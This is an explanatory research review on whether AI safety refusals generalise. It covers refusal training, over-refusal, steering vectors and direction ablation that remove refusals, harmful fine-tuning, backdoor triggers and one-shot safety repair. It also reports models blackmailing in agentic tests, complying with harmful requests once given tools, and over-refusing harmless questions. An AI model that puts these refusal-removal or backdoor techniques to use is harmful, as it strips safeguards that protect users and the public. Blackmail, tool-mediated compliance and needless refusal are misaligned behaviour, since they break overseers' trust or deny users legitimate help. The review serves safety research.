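# Do safety refusals generalise beyond the prompt that revealed them?

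## What does it mean for a refusal to generalise?

Developers train chat models, including the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, to decline certain requests, such as those for help with building a weapon or harassing someone. A refusal is an answer that declines to give what the user asked for, and compliance is an answer that gives it. A refusal generalises when the model also declines the same request, or a similarly harmful one, in settings other than the one where somebody first saw it refuse.

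Suppose four users ask a model how to break into a stranger's email account. The first makes a cold request, meaning that it is the first and only message of the conversation. The second rewords the request to sound like a technician's question. The third chats about email security for four turns (a turn is one user message and the model's answer) and asks in the fifth. The fourth asks for a short story in which a character breaks into the account and explains how. The story is a framing, meaning the setting a user gives a request; role-play, hypothetical cases and simulations are framings too. If the model complied, all four users would get much the same information, so a model that refuses the first should also refuse the others, but often it does not.

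### How models learn to refuse

A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it: they continue the training on a smaller set of examples, which shifts the model's parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output. In supervised fine-tuning each example is a prompt with a good answer, and the training makes that answer more probable. To teach refusal, developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training should make small as

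$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful prompt and $y_r$ its refusal, $x_b$ is a harmless prompt and $y_a$ its helpful answer, and $\ell$ is larger when the model is less likely to produce the answer in the example. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, gives the rule of thumb that a model trained on a mix with about 5% refusal examples often answers about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

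Reinforcement learning may follow, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that score well. In OpenAI's older method, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a score that multiplies an answer's helpfulness by its safety, so a model can also earn reward by giving the harmless part of what the user wants. Such an answer doesn't fit neatly into studies that classify every answer as either refusal or compliance.

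The formula above does not define harm, so training lowers $L$ whenever the model ties refusal to anything that the harmful examples share and the harmless ones lack, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. To test for this, Xue and colleagues took the harmful prompts from a training set and had another model remove the harmful intent, leaving only the harmless content. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless prompts before fine-tuning and 71% afterwards, with $\alpha$ at 0.2. As the researchers paraphrased the prompts further from the original wording, refusals fell to 45%. So the refusal did generalise, but partly to harmless prompts that resembled the training text.

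Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. Kim and Kim (2026) give the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?" in *Refuse without Refusal*. They attribute the problem partly to the stock apology in training answers, which encourages a model to rely on surface cues. When they trained only on the explanation of why a request was harmful, over-refusal dropped and safety stayed about the same.

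### Why one refused prompt says little

If refusal depends partly on wording, rewording a prompt can undo it. Yuan and colleagues show this with o3, an OpenAI model that had gone through the older refusal training. It gave full figures in reply to a dry technical question about pyrotechnics but refused outright when a blunter version asked for the same figures. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) replaced one carefully chosen word with a synonym in harmless prompts that models had refused. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, whereas replacing a word that played no part in the refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

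Chance also affects whether a model refuses, because models normally pick each word with some randomness. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the amount of randomness. A judge model (a language model that labels another model's answers) marked every answer as refusal, partial answer or compliance. For 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. Some of those changes come from the judge's inconsistent labelling. Stability also varied widely by topic, with 89% of requests for copyrighted text falling below Larsen's threshold for stability, against 22% of requests about hacking and none about self-harm. The four models are also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters. Still, the results suggest that a single refusal doesn't show that a model will refuse the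 same prompt every time.

### Trained refusals and interventions

People use "generalise" for two easily confused questions about refusals. The first is whether a trained refusal holds in new settings, where the developer's model is unchanged and only the input varies, as with the four users above.

The other question is whether an intervention that produces or removes refusal on the prompt used to develop it does the same on other prompts. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model or its input, such as further training, meant to alter how the model behaves. Researchers usually find or train an intervention on particular examples. The prompts they use for this are called source prompts, and any others are called held-out prompts.

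Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A model might refuse the email request in all four settings, while an intervention that removes its refusal of the cold request leaves its refusal inside the story intact. Or it might refuse inconsistently at first, and one intervention might raise its refusal rate in every setting. A trained refusal is measured by its rate, and an intervention by how much it changes that rate, so a model that refuses 97% of held-out prompts after an intervention is not evidence of an effect if it refused 97% of them before.

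Researchers can test either kind of generalisation over other prompts, later turns or other contexts. Other prompts are new requests or new wordings, sent with no earlier conversation. Later turns include the conversation so far, and an intervention that works in the first answer may work less well in later ones. In the ten-turn conversations in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), answers became less coherent over time under one of three methods but not under the other two. Other contexts include stories, assigned roles and the use of software tools.

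A model trained to refuse harmful requests in chat can still comply with them when it has tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of a set of harmful requests in ordinary chat, but only 10% of the same requests when it had tools and an instruction to use them, although its internal state still represented the requests as harmful. One possible explanation is that safety training includes too little tool use. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools, and Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the models' misconduct in tests where they acted through tools largely to that gap.

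### Activations, steering vectors and the refusal direction

Some interventions work inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them. These numbers are its activations. They depend on the text at hand, whereas the parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning changes the parameters. Steering leaves them alone and adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations while the model runs:

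$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where $h$ stands for the original activations, $v$ for the steering vector and $\lambda$ for the strength of the push. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the other way.

Researchers commonly find a vector for a trait by collecting pairs of texts, one showing the trait and one lacking it, subtracting the activations of the second from those of the first, and averaging the differences over all pairs. This is meant to cancel out everything except the trait, but it may not. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried the method on 40 datasets, most of them about a model's persona, and found that the effect varied widely between inputs. In several datasets the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs, which an average over the dataset would hide.

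The best-known application to refusal came from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Think of each list of activations as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Let $H$ be a set of harmful prompts, $B$ a set of harmless ones, and $x^{(l)}(t)$ the activations at layer $l$ for prompt $t$, read off near the end of the input, just before the answer starts. The refusal direction, which separates refused from answered requests, is the difference between two averages:

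$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{t \in H} x^{(l)}(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{t \in B} x^{(l)}(t)$$

Adding $r$ to the activations moves them towards those of a typical harmful prompt. Removing it takes a little more care, since different prompts have different amounts of it. With $\hat{r}$ as the same direction scaled to length one, the model's activations become

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

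which deletes whatever part of $x$ lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest untouched. Arditi and colleagues did both in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. With the direction removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. With it added, they refused harmless ones, such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

This is strong evidence that an intervention can generalise to new prompts. But the direction is an average over many source prompts, so we can't infer from this evidence what a change found on a single prompt would do.

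Later work has also narrowed the claim. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in two small models that one direction is enough to switch safety refusals on and off. However, one direction did not fully control refusals that came from an instruction to refuse every request, including harmless ones, and neither did combinations of up to five directions built for such refusals. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the written reasoning also carries part of the refusal.

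### Two ways to misread a result

Researchers testing generalisation can mistake a narrow effect for a general one. Arditi and colleagues mention an early example, a steering vector for refusal that worked when the model answered multiple-choice questions but failed when it wrote long answers. Training results can mislead in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on scenarios that closely resembled a test in which a model can reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Misconduct fell on the test but not on separate audits that did not closely resemble the training data. If the researchers had looked only at the test, they would have concluded that they had fixed the problem, and the test would no longer have served as a warning sign.

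The opposite mistake is to conclude that an intervention has made a model safer in general when the model has only begun to refuse indiscriminately. In one of Xue and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 98% on three separate benchmarks, but the same model also refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, none of which it had refused before. Steering has a similar weakness. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The directions differed considerably, but steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

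Training does not always cause over-refusal, but avoiding it may leave a model more vulnerable to disguised harmful requests. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2-9B in several ways and tested it on harmless prompts that look harmful. It refused 0.4% of them before training and 36% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the training examples included reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, it refused only 0.8%, but disguised harmful requests succeeded 39% of the time. A third method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, cut that success rate to 3% but raised over-refusal to 32%.

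An intervention can also change the refusal rate by making the model's answers incoherent. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), answers had an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when the prompt simply asked for the desired trait. This matters most when the aim is to remove refusals, because nonsense contains no refusal and can be miscounted as compliance. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it is coherent and shows the intended behaviour. In one of their two models, removing three or more directions at once began to garble the answers, and the success score fell.

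## What did changes found on a single prompt do in later conversations?

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is an average over many prompts. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (April 2024), Andrew Mack and his mentor Alex Turner instead trained steering vectors on a single dangerous request. Mack then talked to the steered model about other things to see whether a vector had changed its behaviour in general or only its answer to that request.

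### How the method finds a vector

Mack and Turner's method makes steering vectors without the chosen trait or contrasting pairs of texts that the usual method needs. It adds a vector to the activations at an early layer, then adjusts the vector to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. The reasoning is that early layers may process what the text is about, middle layers may form a plan for the answer, and the last layers may produce the words. If so, an early change that still has a large effect much later has probably altered the plan.

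Written out, the method looks for the vector $\theta$ that achieves

$$\max_{\theta:\,\|\theta\|_2=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{t\in I_i}\left\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\right\|_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/q}$$

$R$ is the length of the vector, which the researcher fixes in advance. There are $n$ prompts, and $I_i$ is the set of token positions to consider in prompt $i$. $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the later layer's activations at position $t$ with the vector added, and $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the same activations without it, so the part between the double bars is the distance the activations have moved. The refusal experiment uses one prompt, so with $p=2$ and $q=1$ the expression is the sum of the squared distances over that prompt's tokens. A larger $p$ favours a big change at a few tokens over a moderate change at many. With only one prompt, $q$ doesn't affect which vector scores best, but it can help the search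 start.

The formula contains no term for refusal or harm. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it until small changes no longer increase the formula's value, and a different starting point may lead to a different vector. Mack trained the vectors one at a time and kept each one orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones so that the search could not find the same vector again.

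When the length limit $R$ is too small, nothing happens, and when it is too large, the model writes gibberish. For most of the examples Mack tried, intermediate values of $R$ gave fluent but different answers. Random vectors had no such range, and at the same length as the successful trained vectors, they mostly just reworded the usual answer. One likely reason is that activation space has so many dimensions that a random vector barely overlaps with the directions later layers respond to. Mack and Turner hypothesise that a short vector with a large effect must therefore lie along something the model uses, but they did not test this much.

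A vector is also easier to test than a strange piece of text that happens to make a model misbehave, because a researcher can add the vector to the model on any prompt and see whether the misbehaviour recurs. Mack argued in a comment under the post that with the text, it's hard to know whether the misbehaviour is systematic.

### One dangerous request and 32 vectors

Mack and Turner ran the refusal experiment on Qwen-14B-Chat, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The source prompt was a one-line question about making a bomb. Without steering, the model politely refused to answer. They trained 32 orthogonal vectors on this prompt, and most of them only changed the wording of the refusal.

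They singled out four changes that did more. With two of them, the model treated the question as part of a game and answered with Dungeons & Dragons rules or a Minecraft recipe. With the other two, numbered 9 and 22, it gave instructions for a real device.

Counting refusals on the source prompt would put all four vectors in the same group, even though the model gave no dangerous information under the game vectors. It had taken the question to mean something else. Mack and Turner needed other prompts to find out what each vector did.

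### Extended conversations

Mack held long conversations with the model under vectors 9 and 22. Under vector 9, the model stopped talking about the real world as early as the second turn. When Mack asked about other weapons, it described ones suited to a fantasy setting. It returned to real weapons after a reminder, and some turns later agreed to give instructions for a weapon of mass destruction. In a new conversation, it complied at first, switched to role-play when Mack asked for specifics, and partly returned to the real world after another reminder.

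Vector 22 led to much the same pattern, except that the model drifted towards computer simulations and mathematical models. Users often put requests inside fiction or simulations to get round a refusal, but here the model supplied the framing itself.

Mack and Turner conclude, with caveats, that both vectors are general anti-refusal directions. In the conversations they published, the model never went back to refusing, even as the requests moved well away from the source prompt. The published answers are mostly generic outlines, though, so they are evidence of compliance but not of how useful they would be to a user.

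Testing on a long conversation can also make it hard to isolate the vector's effect. By the third turn, the model's input includes its own compliant answers and the user's thanks for them, which alone might make the next refusal less likely. A researcher could check this by giving the same conversation to the unsteered model and seeing whether it refuses the next request. Mack and Turner report no such comparison.

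The opening request of the second conversation with vector 9 comes closer to a clean test, because it had no lead-up and differed from the source prompt. The model complied. But Mack and Turner don't show how the unsteered model would have answered, and it might not have refused such a general request.

### Ambiguous questions

Mack and Turner tested the two game vectors on harmless questions that have both an everyday meaning and a game meaning, such as how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds. With the Minecraft vector, the model answered all four questions as if they were about Minecraft. With the Dungeons & Dragons vector, it answered all three as if they were about tabletop games. One of those answers also covered three other games, so the vector may represent something broader than Dungeons & Dragons. This time Mack and Turner also printed the unsteered answers, and without steering the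 model took none of the questions to be about a game.

This is the best controlled of the follow-up tests, although it has the least to do with refusal. It shows that a vector found on a question about bombs can change how a model interprets questions about cats. When steered with the Minecraft vector, the model also gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf in the game, whereas the unsteered model named the right food when Mack asked about Minecraft by name.

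### Subtracting a vector

If adding a vector removes refusal, subtracting it might produce refusal where there was none. Mack and Turner subtracted vector 22, multiplied by ten, and asked the model how to bake a pie, tie shoes and tame a cat. It refused all three requests, treating baking and tying shoes as dangerous and taming a cat as animal abuse.

Vector 9 had a weaker effect. When about the same multiple of it was subtracted, the model explained how to bake a pie, but in Chinese. It declined to answer the other two questions, saying in a mixture of Chinese and English that it didn't know how to do these things.

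Mack and Turner take these results as a sign that they had isolated a real feature of the model, because the reversed vector had a predictable effect. That seems fair for vector 22, and the result matches what Arditi and colleagues saw when they added their refusal direction. The case for vector 9 is weaker, because a claim not to know how to tie shoes isn't a safety refusal, and the switch of language suggests that the subtraction disturbed other things too.

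The two vectors are also less independent than they look. They are orthogonal at the layer where Mack added them, but they caused similar changes at the later layer. In a comment under the post, Mack reported the similarity of these changes on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. It was 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the end of the prompt, compared with an average of 0.25 over all pairs of vectors. Perhaps vectors 9 and 22 affect the same later decision about whether to refuse.

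### A small replication

*ARENA4.0 Capstone* describes a four-day course project in which two self-described beginners, posting as 25Hour and submarat, repeated part of the experiment on a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained 128 vectors on the same source prompt, and several removed the refusal. When they subtracted one of these, the model refused to write a haiku about flowers or tell a joke. On some other prompts, subtracting it only made the answers shorter.

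They add that the vector was often not strictly an anti-refusal vector. The model would list unlikely meanings of the request instead of giving the user what they wanted. Under two other vectors, the model responded to ordinary questions like a crisis helpline, and one user who asked for the nearest airport got a phone number for emotional support. That answer didn't explicitly refuse the request, but it didn't help either. They did not find a Minecraft vector.

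The replication makes it less likely that the anti-refusal result was a quirk of one model. It also shows that the usable range of lengths can be narrow. The researchers settled on a length of about 0.75, although they found that answers began to lose coherence above 0.55 and were mostly nonsense above 0.9.

### The arithmetic and backdoor experiments

Mack and Turner did measure generalisation quantitatively, but for arithmetic rather than refusals. They used the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen base model, which had no chat training, and trained 32 vectors on a single prompt that the model normally answered without showing any working. Seven of the vectors made it reason step by step. On other problems of the same form with different numbers, one of those seven raised accuracy from 11% without steering to 63%.

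This evidence is much firmer than that from the conversations. It includes a baseline and held-out prompts, and a simple text match checked whether each answer was right. But the generalisation is narrow, since every held-out prompt had the same layout as the source prompt. Even with the same layout, the vector's effect varied. The model wrote long explanations on the source prompt and a single line of working on another problem.

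More flexible interventions carried over less well. Mack also trained adapters, which change some of the model's parameters so that the effect depends on the text. One adapter made the model answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese. The model still used Portuguese on new problems, but its mistakes differed from one problem to the next. An adapter is more flexible than a single vector, so it can more easily fit details of the prompt used to train it.

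Another set of experiments looked for backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model to appear only on a certain trigger. Mack fine-tuned small Qwen models to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that certain numbers made them say they loved cheese or repeat a hateful phrase. Mack then trained 100 vectors on one problem without a trigger. Between one and three of the 100 brought out each hidden behaviour, depending on the model.

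The method missed a subtler backdoor, in which the trigger made the model multiply where it should have added, inside reasoning that otherwise looked normal. Neither vectors nor adapters revealed it, even after Mack tried various settings by hand. This makes sense because the objective rewards large changes in the later layer. Going from refusal to compliance is probably a large change, but giving a slightly more revealing answer to a borderline request may not be. So if this kind of search finds no vector that removes a refusal, that is weak evidence that the refusal is robust.

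### How far the refusal results can be trusted

Mack and Turner give no rates for refusals, and they describe the work as in progress and mainly qualitative. The evidence comes from one model and a few vectors they picked because the answers were interesting. Mack judged the conversations by reading them.

With vector 22 subtracted, the model refused all three harmless questions it was asked, but three questions are too few to establish a high refusal rate. If they had been a random sample of harmless questions and the true refusal rate were $r$, the chance of three refusals would be $r^3$, which is 5% when $r$ is about 0.37. The result is therefore compatible with a model that refuses well under half of such questions. Mack also chose the questions by hand, so the result is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

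The requests in the conversations also stayed close to the topic of weapons. Nobody tested whether vector 9 or 22 removes refusals of requests about fraud, harassment or self-harm, so "general anti-refusal direction" is a strong description given the evidence.

Mack discovered after the experiment that the prompts had used a non-standard chat format, and a model may refuse less reliably when its input doesn't look like its training data. In a preliminary repeat with the right format, one of the first four vectors removed the refusal and another again produced Minecraft answers, which makes the format less of a concern.

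A deeper objection from readers of the post was that a steering vector can put the model into an internal state that no ordinary text would produce, in which case the behaviour shows only how the model can be made to act. The reply was that the method doesn't aim at any particular behaviour, and that it did find backdoors the researchers knew were there. This is some reassurance, but the reply also included a call to measure how many of the behaviours are natural, and there was no such measurement. The objection matters more for predicting what users will see in practice than for deciding whether a vector generalises, since a wholly artificial change could still work on every prompt.

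Mack's later *Deep Causal Transcoding* reported some of the missing numbers. It trained vectors on 2 to 16 prompts and scored them on 100 held-out harmful requests. Vectors from a linear approximation generalised less well than those from a fuller method.

### Power Steering

The linear approximation is still attractive because it is so much cheaper. For a small push $\delta$ at the early layer, the later layer moves by about $J\delta$, where $J$, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each number at the early layer affects each number at the later one. The most effective direction is then

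$$v_1=\arg\max_{\|v\|_2=1}\|Jv\|_2$$

and further directions follow by repeating the search at right angles to the ones already found. Mathematicians call these the top right singular vectors of $J$.

A reader asked under the 2024 post whether such vectors would work. Mack hadn't tried exactly that, but had tried a closely related method on the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model with the bomb question, without interesting results. The two methods are very close because, with $p=2$ and $q=1$, Mack and Turner's objective for a short vector is approximately $\|J\theta\|_2^2$, which has the same best directions.

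Two years later, the idea did work on newer and larger models. Ayyub and Strand call the method Power Steering in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*. A March 2026 post with the same name introduced it. The method finds the top vectors for a pair of layers in about 15 passes through the model, without computing all of $J$.

Ayyub and Strand tested Power Steering on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions from Anthropic about the risks of advanced AI. They compared it with Mack and Turner's method and with the usual averaging over contrasting pairs. Both newer methods steered the model more strongly than averaging did, and their vectors carried over better from one set of questions to another. Power Steering came close to Mack and Turner's method when measured only by which first token the model favoured, but Mack and Turner's method did modestly better when a judge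 model labelled full answers.

Because searching each pair of layers takes so little compute, Ayyub and Strand could search every pair in the model. Using one prompt, a request for a phishing email, they found vectors that removed the model's refusal. These vectors also removed refusals in AdvBench, a standard collection of several hundred harmful requests, but only in some of its harm categories.

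So a change found on one prompt can stop refusals well beyond that prompt without stopping all of them. This could happen in at least two ways. The model may refuse different harms partly through different directions, as Joad and colleagues suggest, so that a vector found on phishing misses some of those directions. Or there may be one shared direction, but the model refuses some categories too firmly for the vector to overcome at the same strength. Researchers could tell these apart by gradually strengthening the vector. If the model stopped refusing the remaining categories one after another while its answers stayed coherent, that would favour a shared direction. If it kept refusing them until it produced gibberish, the vector was probably missing something that those refusals depend on.

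## Can training on one refusal make a model refuse in general?

Ayyub and Strand removed many refusals with vectors they had found on one prompt. Training on one prompt can also restore refusals. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took models that had lost their refusals and trained them on a single example of a refused request. Afterwards the models gave harmful answers to few or none of 330 other harmful requests. Anthropic researchers saw a much narrower effect when they trained Claude on thousands of examples of good behaviour.

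### Repairing a damaged model

Companies such as OpenAI let customers fine-tune their models on the customers' own data, which can undo the safety training. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a GPT model on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, was enough to compromise it.

To cause this damage, the researchers fine-tuned open models on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. To repair it, they trained each model on one question about getting past a system's security checks, paired with a two-sentence refusal. They trained for ten epochs, or passes through the training data, so the single example produced ten small updates. They then tested each model on 330 requests from HEx-PHI, a standard collection of harmful prompts that didn't overlap with their candidates for the repair example. A classifier judged whether each answer was harmful.

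| Model | Harmful answers before damage | After damage | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Mistral's harmful answers fell from 325 to 54, compared with 78 in the original model. Llama gave no harmful answers to the 330 requests, which is impressive but doesn't mean that it never complies. A model with a true rate of 0.9% would still have about a 5% chance of giving none.

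The repair also worked when the damage was harder to undo. In one version, the damaging data included the repair question itself with a harmful answer, and the results almost matched those in the table. In another, Zhang and colleagues trained models to comply mainly when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The repair example contained no trigger, yet harmful answers to prompts with the trigger fell from 92.7% to 0.0% in Llama and from 82.4% to 18.2% in Mistral. In a third version, the closest the experiments came to role-play, the models learned to call themselves an absolutely obedient agent. The repair reduced their harmful answers from 82–90% to 0–16%.

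Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. After fine-tuning on summaries of everyday chats, Llama gave harmful answers to 30.9% of the requests. The same repair example cut this to zero without making the summaries worse.

The repair worked about as well when the models had been trained on more harmful examples. After training on 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, the repaired models still gave harmful answers to only 0.0% (Llama), 17.0% (Mistral) and 10.6% (Qwen) of the requests. Using more repair examples barely improved safety and made the models noticeably worse at writing database queries, the task their users had wanted.

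### Which refusals worked best

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 repair examples, one at a time, on a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat that gave harmful answers 95.2% of the time. Three were examples they call general refusals, including the one about security checks, and these reduced the rate to 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3%. The other 11 each came from a specific category of harm and reduced it to between 0.6% and 16.4%. Examples about illegal activity (0.6%) and privacy (1.2%) worked nearly as well as the general ones. Those about hate speech (12.4%), personal financial advice (15.2%) and malware (16.4%) worked least well.

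Training on even the malware example removed more than four fifths of the harmful answers, so all these refusals generalised well beyond their own topics. It's less clear why some generalised better than others. A broad question, such as how to cause damage, may resemble more of the test requests. But the question about security checks is hardly broader than the one about malware, and both concern computer security. Each category had only one example, so the wording could matter as much as the topic.

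Zhang and colleagues also give only one overall rate for each example, so their results don't show whether the malware example repaired refusals about malware but not other categories. Ayyub and Strand found a similarly uneven effect with their phishing vectors, which affected only some categories of AdvBench.

The answer used to repair a model doesn't have to be a proper refusal. In one example from a public Anthropic dataset, the user asks for something bad and the assistant replies that it doesn't understand. Training on this exchange cut the rate of harmful answers to zero in both Llama models, 19.6% in Mistral and 11.7% in Qwen. The exchange seems unlikely to teach a model which requests are harmful, so the models probably relied on what they already knew.

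The main repair example won a search over 256 candidates. The search looks for the selection $w$ that achieves

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim H}\,D\big(\pi_0(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot|x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\,D\big(\pi_*(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot|x)\big)+\lambda\|w\|^2$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_*$ is the model damaged by fine-tuning, and $\pi_w$ is the model repaired with the selected example. $D$ measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give possible answers. The first term is small when the repaired model responds to the harmful prompts $H$ as the original did. The second is small when it responds to the ordinary task prompts $T$ as the fine-tuned model did. The last term helps the search settle on a small number of examples.

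The repair used one training example, but choosing it required a copy of the undamaged model and a set of harmful prompts. The repair therefore relied on more information than "one example is enough" suggests. The range from 0.0% to 16.4% roughly indicates how much the choice of example matters.

### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues think one refusal can stand in for many because all refusals change the model in nearly the same way. Their evidence comes from gradients. A gradient lists, for every parameter, how quickly the loss on an example rises as that parameter increases. (The loss is the quantity $\ell$ that training makes small.) Each training step moves the parameters a little way against the gradient:

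$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\, g$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. If two examples have similar gradients, then a step on either one changes the model similarly.

A model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices, so the gradient for each of these is a matrix as well. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns:

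$$g=\sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Each $u_i v_i^{\top}$ is a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the same row, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The rank is the number of patterns with a strength above zero. A matrix has low rank if it needs only a few patterns, and people also use the term loosely when a few patterns make up nearly all of it. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues computed the share of the total that the strongest $k$ patterns account for:

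$$\mathrm{CER}(k)=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

For refusal gradients, the top 20 patterns accounted for between 86% and 95%, depending on the model.

They then compared the gradient from one refusal with the average gradient over the whole set of refusals. If the columns of $U$ are the directions $u_i$ for the single refusal and those of $\bar U$ are the directions for the average, the overlap is

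$$\phi=\frac{\|U^{\top}\bar U\|_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank} U,\ \operatorname{rank}\bar U)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U^{\top}\bar U$. The score is 0 when the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 when one set lies within the space that the other spans. The three general refusals scored between 0.75 and 0.94 across four models. For comparison, two random sets of 20 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B, would score about 0.005.

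In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues changed the damaged models without training, using only the strongest patterns of a refusal gradient. About 20 patterns were enough to restore the original level of safety, which supports the idea that the repair is a simple change.

However, the low rank of a single gradient is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens. Any short example would therefore give a low-rank gradient, even if it had nothing to do with refusal. The overlap with an average over many refusals is more informative, because that average includes far more tokens.

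But the overlap score ignores sign. A gradient $g$ and its opposite $-g$ have the same directions $u_i$ up to sign, so they would score 1 even though a step on one would undo a step on the other. The scores therefore show that different refusals affect the same part of the model, but the repair experiment is needed to show that they also push it the same way.

Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap only for the general refusals, which all worked almost perfectly. Two comparisons would make the explanation more convincing. The first is with the malware refusal, which should overlap less with the average than the general refusals do if overlap explains success. The second is with a short, helpful answer to a harmless question. If that also scored around 0.8, the overlap would have little to do with refusal.

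The researchers also prove a theorem about how fast the repair works. It assumes that only about $r$ directions matter for how the loss curves, and that the gradient stays large until the loss is close to its minimum. The number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss $\mathcal{L}^*$ is then

$$t=O\!\left(r\,\frac{\ell_c}{\mu}\,\log\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

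where $\ell_c$ limits the curvature, $\mu$ describes how steep the loss is away from the minimum, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$ is the loss at the start. The number of parameters doesn't appear, which fits the finding that Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten epochs. Since $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the training example, though, the theorem only explains why a model learns that one refusal quickly. It doesn't explain why the model then refuses 330 other requests.

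### Multi-turn, role-play and over-refusal tests

Zhang and colleagues' main result shows that a refusal can generalise across topics when each request is direct and starts a new conversation. They ran no multi-turn safety test, did not test harmful requests placed inside a role-play or story, and used no over-refusal benchmark.

They did check that the models still did ordinary work. Llama, fine-tuned on school maths mixed with 100 harmful examples, solved 84.7% of the test problems both before and after the repair. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed either. These results rule out the indiscriminate refusal of maths problems that Xue and colleagues saw. However, over-refusal mostly affects harmless prompts that look harmful, unlike questions about sums and databases.

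There is some reason to expect that training on one refusal could also make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues changed the model directly with the refusal gradient and varied the strength of the change. Below about 0.8 times the normal strength, many harmful answers remained. Above 1.2 times, the model began to refuse harmless requests and its task performance dropped quickly. The ten training updates presumably stayed between these limits, but a test with harmless requests that mention weapons or drugs would show how close they came to the upper one.

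### Did the example teach refusal or restore it?

All the models in the study had refused harmful requests before they were damaged. The repair example may have only restored a behaviour that the damage had suppressed, rather than teaching the models something new.

The rates in the table favour this reading. After training on the same example, the three models ranked in the same order of safety as before the damage, and each was a little safer than its original. If the example had taught refusal from scratch, there would be no particular reason for Mistral to end up near its old rate. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, or Mistral could be harder to train.

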